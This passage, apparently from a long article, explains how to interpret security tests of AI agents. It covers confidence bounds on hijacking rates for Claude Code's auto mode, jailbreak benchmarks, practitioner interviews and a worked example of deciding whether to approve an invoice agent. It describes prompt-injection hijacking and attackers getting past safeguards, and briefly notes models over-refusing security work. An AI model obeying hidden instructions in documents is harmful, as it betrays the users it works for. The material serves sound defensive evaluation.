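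A test that found many failures provides better evidence for auto mode. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 scenarios, also run ten times each. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode, although Anthropic ran this test itself.

Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, so it didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. Readers who saw only the zero could easily miss these details. The programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic employee who wrote that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in untrusted material and send information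 out. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

### The rule of three

If attacks have a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

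The approximation is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 720 independent attempts, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%. This bound is one-sided because the lower end is zero. The two-sided Wilson interval used for the DeepSeek R1 scores would extend to 0.5%.

Even a 0.4% attack success rate can be too high for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted material. At that rate, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks would succeed. The true rate may be far lower, but 720 attempts without a successful attack are too few to establish that.

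### When ten runs count as one

The 0.4% bound assumes that all 720 runs are independent. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task, so they probably tend to have the same result. If they always did, the test would have only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

The usual formula for the effective sample size covers the cases in between:

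effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar runs of the same scenario are. All 720 runs count when *ρ* = 0, and the formula gives 720/10 = 72 when *ρ* = 1.

*ρ* can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because every run has the same result. Anthropic's browser test can serve as a rough substitute. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts on Opus 5 (with extended thinking on) succeeded, and all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. If the runs had been independent, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. These figures imply a *ρ* of about 0.35 if the successes were spread evenly over the 11 scenarios, and about 0.85 if they were as concentrated as possible.

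If *ρ* was similar in the Trajectory Labs test, its 720 runs gave about as much information as 80 to 170 independent runs. The upper bound would then be between 1.7% and 3.6%, which is below 4% but well above 0.4%. This is only an estimate, because the two tests used different scenarios, *ρ* may be different for very rare failures, and the formula is an approximation when used this way.

More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't have helped much. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by *ρ*. With 72 scenarios and a *ρ* of 0.35, that limit is about 206, so the upper bound can't fall below about 1.5% however often the tester repeats them. Running 720 different scenarios once each would have given a bound of 0.4%, though writing that many would take far more work than repeating 72.

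Repeated runs help find attacks that work only occasionally. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. But a prompt that produces one harmful response in 20 still has a safe majority verdict, and a hijacker may need only one success. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates that started near zero with few runs per prompt and rose with more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Ten runs are a reasonable compromise, but they would still have a 60% chance of missing an attack that works one time in 20.

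The comparison with Codex also depends on the number of scenarios. Each scenario had only ten runs, so the 42 successful attacks against Auto-review must come from at least five scenarios. A paired comparison with Claude's results, which had no successful attacks, gives a p-value of 6% if the 42 came from exactly five scenarios and 3% or less if they came from six or more. Claude Code in auto mode probably resisted these attacks better than Codex with Auto-review, but the evidence could be much weaker than it looks from the 42-to-zero count.

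Testers who find no failures can publish an upper bound on the failure rate under each assumption about independence. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) checked whether coding agents' solutions would lose their passing verdicts under restricted conditions, and none did. For one group of solutions, it gives an upper bound of 4.95% if the solutions are independent and 11.29% if only the 25 tasks are independent. It adds a third bound, 27.17%, which counts as failures 13 solutions that it couldn't evaluate. Anthropic's post gives no upper bound.

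### Attacks that the test did not include

Later in August, an independent researcher made a small number of targeted attempts against Claude Code in auto mode, and more than half succeeded, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. If those attempts had been a random sample of the same kinds of attack as the 72 scenarios, that result would be very unlikely even at a true success rate of 4%. But both results can be correct, because the researcher was looking for something that worked against this product, whereas Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model.

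A confidence bound applies to the population of attacks that the test sampled. Suppose 95% of the attacks on a company resemble those in the test and never succeed, while the other 5% are of a different kind and succeed 60% of the time. Overall, 3% of attacks succeed, but a test that samples only the first kind will find no failures, however large it is. Attackers also switch to whatever works, so the 5% share would probably grow.

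Anthropic's own reports show how much the rate depends on the attacks. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 describes a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, after training on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5, one of the three models with a clean result in the Trajectory Labs test, 9.7% of the attempts succeeded, and 31 scenarios had at least one success. With the probes on, 2.4% of the attempts succeeded, and 20 scenarios had at least one success. Anthropic didn't use the auto mode classifier in this test, so the results don't contradict the clean result, but they show that a model can resist one set of attacks almost perfectly and be fairly easy to hijack with another.

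A model's score can also change when a benchmark gets new attacks. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the chance of hijacking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card. In between, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the set-up had changed slightly.

The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A buyer who applied the coding result to an agent that clicks through websites would badly underestimate the risk.

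In both system cards, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". CAISI's experiments with adapted attacks had shown the same thing.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound tells a reader which rates remain possible, but not how strongly the result favours a low rate over a high one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate half as high. For a clean result on *n* independent prompts,

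likelihood ratio = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*.

The reader multiplies this ratio by their earlier odds that the model has the unacceptable rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and an unacceptable rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the clean result hardly changes the odds.

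For the Trajectory Labs test, the answer again depends on whether the runs are independent. Suppose a reader initially thinks a true failure rate of 1% is as likely as one of 0.5%. After 720 independent runs with no failures, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to under 3%. If the test provides only as much evidence as 72 independent runs, the probability falls only to 41%.

Kaur rearranges the formula to find how many independent prompts a test with no failures needs to support a given claim. The columns show the unacceptable rate.

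| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the unacceptable rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
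| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

To get the row for a factor of 10, set the likelihood ratio to 0.1 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.1 / ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)).

With *p* = 1%, this is −2.3026 / ln(0.99/0.995) = −2.3026 / −0.005038 ≈ 457.1, so the test needs 458 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many. Kaur therefore concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can provide useful evidence about common failures, but no affordable benchmark can rule out very rare ones.

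Which row applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a company considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the last row applies. At a rate of 1%, the Trajectory Labs test exceeds the factor of 10 if we use its nominal sample size. If its effective sample size is between 80 and 170, it might not reach the factor of 2.

### Clean results and single failures

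Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a test with exactly one failure. For 520 prompts, it is stronger when the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13% and weaker when the rate is below that. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 720 independent runs it would be just under 0.1%.

Kaur found that when the unacceptable model's failure rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer model at this rate. A tester would expect about five failures from the unacceptable model and between two and three from the acceptable one, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. The same is true at any rate above about 0.27%. Kaur's finding therefore doesn't mean that 520 clean responses cancel out a known failure.

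### Attacks that work on everything

The value of a jailbreak or a whole attack campaign as a test likewise depends on how much more often it succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1). If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1).

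A successful attack can be just as uninformative. In the second case, a success raises the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6% (0.90/0.85). A buyer therefore learns little from a high attack success rate unless the tester also tried the attack on models known to be acceptable. Kaur recommends also trying it on a model known to be vulnerable, as a positive control. GPT-5.6 Sol partly served this purpose in the Trajectory Labs test. Opus 4.7 would have been a more natural choice, since the attacks were developed against it, but Anthropic left it out of the published results.

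Kaur warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last response, has run one campaign. To get a second independent trial, the tester has to start again with another expert or a fresh automated attacker.

Kaur's sample sizes depend on several assumptions. Kaur assumes the harm rates, because developers publish few estimates, and treats the prompts as approximately independent. Kaur gives a correction for related prompts, but the table doesn't include it. Kaur also sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If it were a tenth, reaching a factor of 10 at an unacceptable rate of 1% would take 255 prompts instead of 458. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have an interest in more demanding tests, but the formulas are elementary, as Kaur says,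 and anyone can check them.

### What one reproduced failure settles

A single failure is much stronger evidence when the question is whether something can happen at all. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure as 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the chance that the procedure reports a failure when the model can't produce one. If *ε* is 1%, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. A clean result barely lowers those odds if the failure is rare, because most tests of a model that can produce it would also come out clean.

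So if another tester can reproduce the independent researcher's attack on the same version of Claude Code, the 720 clean runs are no reason to doubt that someone can hijack it in auto mode. If the attack works repeatedly, they are also no reason to dismiss it as a fluke.

But those successes don't show how often a company's agent would be hijacked. The success rate of one chosen attack measures how reliable that attack is, not how many attackers will use it or how often the agent will meet the conditions it needs. A company therefore can't estimate the number of hijackings by multiplying that rate by the number of documents its agent reads.

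They also don't show that Codex or another rival is safer. An attack designed for one product may fail against another that has an equally serious weakness elsewhere. Gray Swan's benchmark has this problem on a larger scale, since people compete to hijack particular models and their successful attacks become test items. Anthropic says that the targeted models typically do worse on these items, and in September it reported scores only for models that had not been in the competitions. To compare two products fairly after one has failed, a tester would have to put as much effort into designing attacks for the other.

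## How practitioners turn such results into decisions

Companies can rarely put that much effort into every model they consider, so they have to choose on incomplete evidence. Hardy and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people use test scores in such choices. They interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, of whom eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. Some had decided against using public benchmarks.

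The interviewees found benchmarks useful for comparing models, but only the researchers treated a better score as sufficient. In all three fields, a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist who built tests for safety features became "very nervous" when colleagues thought a benchmark showed a product was ready to launch. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product or hold one back because of a benchmark, so bad scores may stop models mostly during development.

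Hardy and colleagues tagged 18 interview passages as comparisons between models and only three as decisions about whether to use a model for a task.

Many of the product teams relied on their own tests. One engineer built benchmarks for particular industries and kept the data private so that model providers couldn't train on it. A chief technology officer found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers care about, so his company checked its models' output by hand. Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

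The interviewees were describing their own work, and Hardy and colleagues recruited some of them on the recommendation of others. Judging by job titles, none appears to be a security buyer, and they were asked about well-known public benchmarks. A team that distrusts those benchmarks might trust a fifty-prompt blog post even less, or more because it covers the relevant model.

### Later interviews

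Interviews from 2025 suggest that practitioners start with informal testing. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports these interviews with 19 people who build products on existing models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out prompts and judging the answers by feel. Some consulted leaderboards, in one case to "narrow down my search", but nobody ran a large benchmark suite on a finished product. The biggest difficulty came after testing, when teams couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model had caused a failure. An outside test of the model on its own can help find the cause, but only if the company also tests its own set-up.

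Published scores can also lead people to choose the wrong model. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how they select models. They struggled to relate raw scores to their own work, and said seeing them would make them more likely to pick the top scorer, even if another model did as well in practice. The team therefore shows quality ratings on a five-point scale. This suits small tests because models whose results differ by only a few prompts will often get the same rating, though they can still fall on either side of a boundary between ratings.

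Habit also influences which models people use. Computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) relied mainly on their peers when choosing a model, and sometimes waited for others to try it first. Once they found a satisfactory one, they kept using it in later projects. If security teams do the same, a blog post about a model could influence their choices long after the tested version is retired.

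Two studies include people who deal with security. In *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), practitioners described checking a model's findings against standards and other tools, or reproducing the suspected flaw in an isolated environment. These checks are sensible, but they concern whether to trust a model's output more than which model to choose. One of the 15 participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that a customer who visits a supplier's data centre still has to take its security on trust.

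The evidence on actual decisions is thin. None of these studies followed a security team from reading an evaluation to approving or rejecting a model.

### Advice from practitioners

*Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) is a guide from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, to choosing models for a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. It describes a test of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models examined 80,054 simulated log records and rated how likely they were to be synthetic, from 0 to 100. In each of five rounds, the same model reviewed the logs in four roles, such as threat hunter and network analyst. Talos averaged the four ratings in each round, then took the median of the five rounds.

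It also measured time and cost, including the cost of refusals and failed attempts. It measured the gap between the median and the lowest score because an unusually bad answer does more harm in this work than an unusually good one helps. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score. Bianco advises buyers to look for sufficient quality "at a cost, speed, consistency, and failure rate my workflow can tolerate".

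All the logs in the test were synthetic, so a model that called everything synthetic would have got a perfect score. AISLE's first tests of small models had the same gap. A company that copies the method should add some real logs. It may also want more rounds, since a setting that goes wrong one time in ten would produce no bad results in five rounds 59% of the time.

In *The “Best” AI Model Is Getting Harder to Define*, an eSecurity Planet article, Paxton-Fear (2026) bases the choice of a model for application security on vulnerability detection, accuracy, cost, human review, data handling and deployment needs. Testing the model can't settle the last two. A company that must keep customer data on its own computers can rule out every closed model before reading any evaluation. Human review is easy to overlook because the price of a scan doesn't include it.

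Buyers also differ in what they count as a failure. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models get in the way of security teams responding to live incidents. A bank may be pleased that its customer chatbot refuses to discuss malware, while its incident responders need a model that will discuss it.

### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the seven cases on points that affect how much a buyer can conclude. The case on wording and conversation length has two rows because it includes two separate tests.

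| Case | Items | Runs per item | Wordings | Exact version named | Data published | Who gains | Later checks | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco on DeepSeek R1 | 50 tasks | Up to 240 prompts per task | Many, written by a program | Model names | Totals, attack code | Cisco | CAISI found a similar weakness | R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview |
| CAISI on DeepSeek | Not given for the security tests | Not given | One jailbreaking technique | Model names | Summary rates | US government | CAISI found some cheating in its cyber tests | R1-0528 without filters was easy to jailbreak |
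| Conley and Chang on conversations | 2,006 prompts and about 466 attacks per model | Apparently one | Attacker adapts | Model names and modes | Success rates | Cisco | None known | The two tests rank some models differently |
| CrowdStrike on political words | 50 tasks | 5 | 121 | Only for DeepSeek | Selected rates | CrowdStrike | None known | R1's code security may depend on the system prompt |
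| AISLE on small models | 3 pieces of code | Mostly 1, later 3 | Few, often with hints | Model names | Prompts, transcripts | AISLE | Several, with mixed results | Some small models recognize a known flaw in an isolated function |
| Echo on three models | 3 projects | 1 | One scaffold | Model names | Totals | Echo | Projects still unnamed | One scan misses many flaws |
| Veracode on successive models | 80 tasks | Not given | One per task | Model names | Averages, some scores | Veracode | A blogger found mismatched averages | Claude Opus 5.5 writes safer code than Opus 4.1 on such tasks |
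| Anthropic on auto mode | 72 scenarios | 10 | One attack per scenario | Model names | Success rates | Anthropic | New attacks succeeded | Attacks like these succeed less than about 4% of the time |

The number of items in a test is a poor guide to how much practitioners can conclude from it. Fifty tasks were enough to distinguish R1 from o1-preview, but CrowdStrike's 30,250 responses per model did not establish what caused the extra flaws.

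In several cases, the missing comparison would have taken little work. Echo needed a few repeat scans, and AISLE needed the repaired version of a function it already had. A buyer can sometimes run such a comparison in an afternoon.

Outsiders found the most fault with AISLE, which had also published the most for them to check. A buyer who only counted published corrections would therefore penalize AISLE for its openness and rate Echo's study higher because nobody can yet examine the projects.

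The results also stay useful for different lengths of time. A company that still runs R1's files can keep using Cisco's and CAISI's findings because those files don't change, but the results for Claude Code may stop applying with the next update.

### Who gains from the result

A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Suspicion is reasonable because every publisher in the table had an interest in its own result. Cisco, AISLE, Echo and Veracode sell products that their findings favour. Anthropic wants customers to trust auto mode, and the US government wants buyers to choose American models.

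Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would leave buyers with very little evidence, because the people who know how to test code security mostly work for companies that sell security products. Veracode could repeat its test for more than a year partly because the results help it sell scanners.

A commercial interest is more likely to affect the choice of test, the headline and the advice than the counts. These publishers have reported figures that didn't suit them. Cisco reported that an American open model did about as badly as DeepSeek's, and AISLE added its false alarms to a post that praised small models. A reasonable buyer can accept the counts, judge the design separately, and give no extra weight to advice that the test didn't cover, such as Cisco's on guardrails.

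Selective publication is harder to deal with because readers can't see the missing results. Suppose a company tries 20 different sets of fifty prompts on a model that complies 20% of the time, and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 31%. So a reported 31% is compatible with a true rate of 20% if the publisher may have tried many sets. But selection alone couldn't have made a model with a 20% rate comply with all fifty prompts, as Cisco reported, however many tests Cisco might have left out.

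If the company instead runs one test on each of 20 models and publishes only the worst result, the buyer doesn't need to discount that result for having been selected. The company would have published the same score whether the model was unsafe or unlucky, so the selection doesn't make either explanation more likely. The buyer does need to start from realistic odds that any given model is unsafe, and shouldn't assume that the other 19 did equally badly.

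Before relying on a small difference, a buyer should ask how many prompt sets and attacks the publisher tried on the same model, and whether it chose them before seeing the results. If the publisher doesn't answer, the buyer can still use the large differences.

### Standardized alternatives

A fixed procedure leaves a publisher less room to choose. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines the company's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial. This test checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when the user tries common adversarial techniques, so a good result is weaker evidence about attacks designed for a particular model. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

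The index score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the weights were two-thirds and one-third, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 86.7, and so would one that refuses 85% and answers 90%. The first model might suit a public chatbot better and the second a security operations centre, so buyers should look at the two rates separately.

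Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA and Microsoft to develop a list of business risks for the launch of its index, with "support" from 24 other organizations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Gray Swan. It is unclear whether that support included money. Some of the partners sell security products and others develop models, so they have an interest in the results. Their conflicting interests may offer some protection against bias, as may using the same procedure for every model.

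The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment. It also leaves out data privacy and malicious tool calls. Tests for model theft and for attempts to extract a model's safety policy are still to come. A gap between closed and open-weight models may simply be due to the developers' filters, which were on only for the closed models.

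Other organizations offer different standardized tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Cyber Index, which combines three benchmarks of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. Its partners include IBM and NVIDIA. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. On its chemical misuse test, an attacker has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's.

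The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, grades more than 40 models from A to F and updates the grades monthly, which helps them keep up with new model versions. It uses over 200 adversarial prompts per model, about the number needed to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. Cisco has also moved towards open tests. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) released an open benchmark for agents that analyse, attack, defend and repair software. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the attacker's cost, which may be the easiest measure to use in a business decision because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker would gain.

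Standardized tests work well for drawing up a shortlist. But they don't use the buyer's own instructions, documents and tools, so the buyer still has to work out what a score means for the product.

### A decision about an invoice agent

For example, suppose a company wants to use a cheap new model in an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. Its main worry is agent hijacking. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that hidden instructions succeed either 5% of the time, which is acceptable, or 20% of the time, which is not. Two of the last 20 models the company assessed were unacceptable, so it starts with a 10% probability that this one is too, or odds of 1 to 9.

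A security vendor has published a test with fifty prompts, each containing a different document with hidden instructions, and eight of the attacks succeeded. The likelihood ratio for that result is

(0.20/0.05)^8 × (0.80/0.95)^42 ≈ 48

Multiplying the prior odds by 48 gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 that the model is unacceptable, or a probability of 84%.

The best decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. The company estimates that approving an unacceptable model would cost $400,000 and that rejecting an acceptable one would cost $100,000 in lost savings. It could also approve the model but have a clerk confirm every payment. This would cost $15,000 in staff time and reduce the damage from an unacceptable model to $80,000.

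Finally, it could test the model in-house before deciding. The team would put hidden instructions in 100 varied invoices, run them through its own agent, and reject the model if more than ten attacks succeeded. This would cost $10,000 in staff time and another $20,000 from the delay. If the results are independent, the test would approve an unacceptable model 0.6% of the time and reject an acceptable one 1.2% of the time.

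If *p* is the probability that the model is unacceptable, the expected costs in thousands of dollars are:

- approve: 400*p*
- approve with limits: 15 + 80*p*
- test first: about 31 + *p*
- reject: 100 × (1 − *p*)

The cheapest option is approval when *p* is below about 5%, approval with limits between 5% and 20%, a test between 20% and 68%, and rejection above 68%. At 84%, the company should reject the model.

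### When the version or wording differs

That decision assumes that the vendor tested what the company will use. Suppose the vendor used an older version of the model, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the finding still applies. If it doesn't, the company is back to its original 10%. The new probability is

0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 10% = 47%.

The vendor may also have given its agent different instructions. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the finding carries over to its own wording, the probability is 25%. If both the version and the wording differ, and the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that the finding applies is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the probability is 17%.

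The table shows the expected cost of each option in thousands of dollars. One row covers 50 prompts so similar that they provide only as much information as 25 independent ones.

| Situation | Probability unacceptable | Approve | Approve with limits | Test first | Reject | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 10% | 40 | 23 | 31 | 90 | Approve with limits |
| Same version and wording | 84% | 337 | 82 | 32 | 16 | Reject |
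| Same, but related prompts | 44% | 174 | 50 | 32 | 56 | Test first |
| Older version | 47% | 188 | 53 | 32 | 53 | Test first |
| Different wording | 25% | 99 | 35 | 31 | 75 | Test first |
| Older version and different wording | 17% | 70 | 29 | 31 | 83 | Approve with limits |

The same blog post can therefore justify three different decisions. The 50% and 20% chances are guesses, but the company can improve them with little effort. For example, it could run a dozen of the vendor's prompts on the new version with its own instructions. It should also raise the 50% figure if the developer hasn't addressed the weakness, because FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that an old jailbreak can work unchanged on a new version.

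If the team has to decide by Friday and can't finish its test, approval with limits is the cheapest remaining option when the prompts are related or the wording differs. When only the version is older, limits and rejection cost about the same. Higher stakes favour testing. If every loss from an unacceptable model were ten times as large, the company should test first even in the table's last row, where approval with limits would cost about $154,000 and a test about $35,000.

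A clean result would have been much less useful. If none of the vendor's fifty attacks had succeeded, the probability would have fallen almost to zero for the tested version, but only from 10% to 5% for the new version, given a 50% chance that the result applies to it. The eight successes raised the new version's probability to 47%. When most models are acceptable to begin with and nobody is sure that a test matches the product, a bad result changes the odds far more than a good one. That would be a sound reason for the practice, which Hardy and colleagues heard about, of rejecting a model over a bad score but not approving one on a good score alone.
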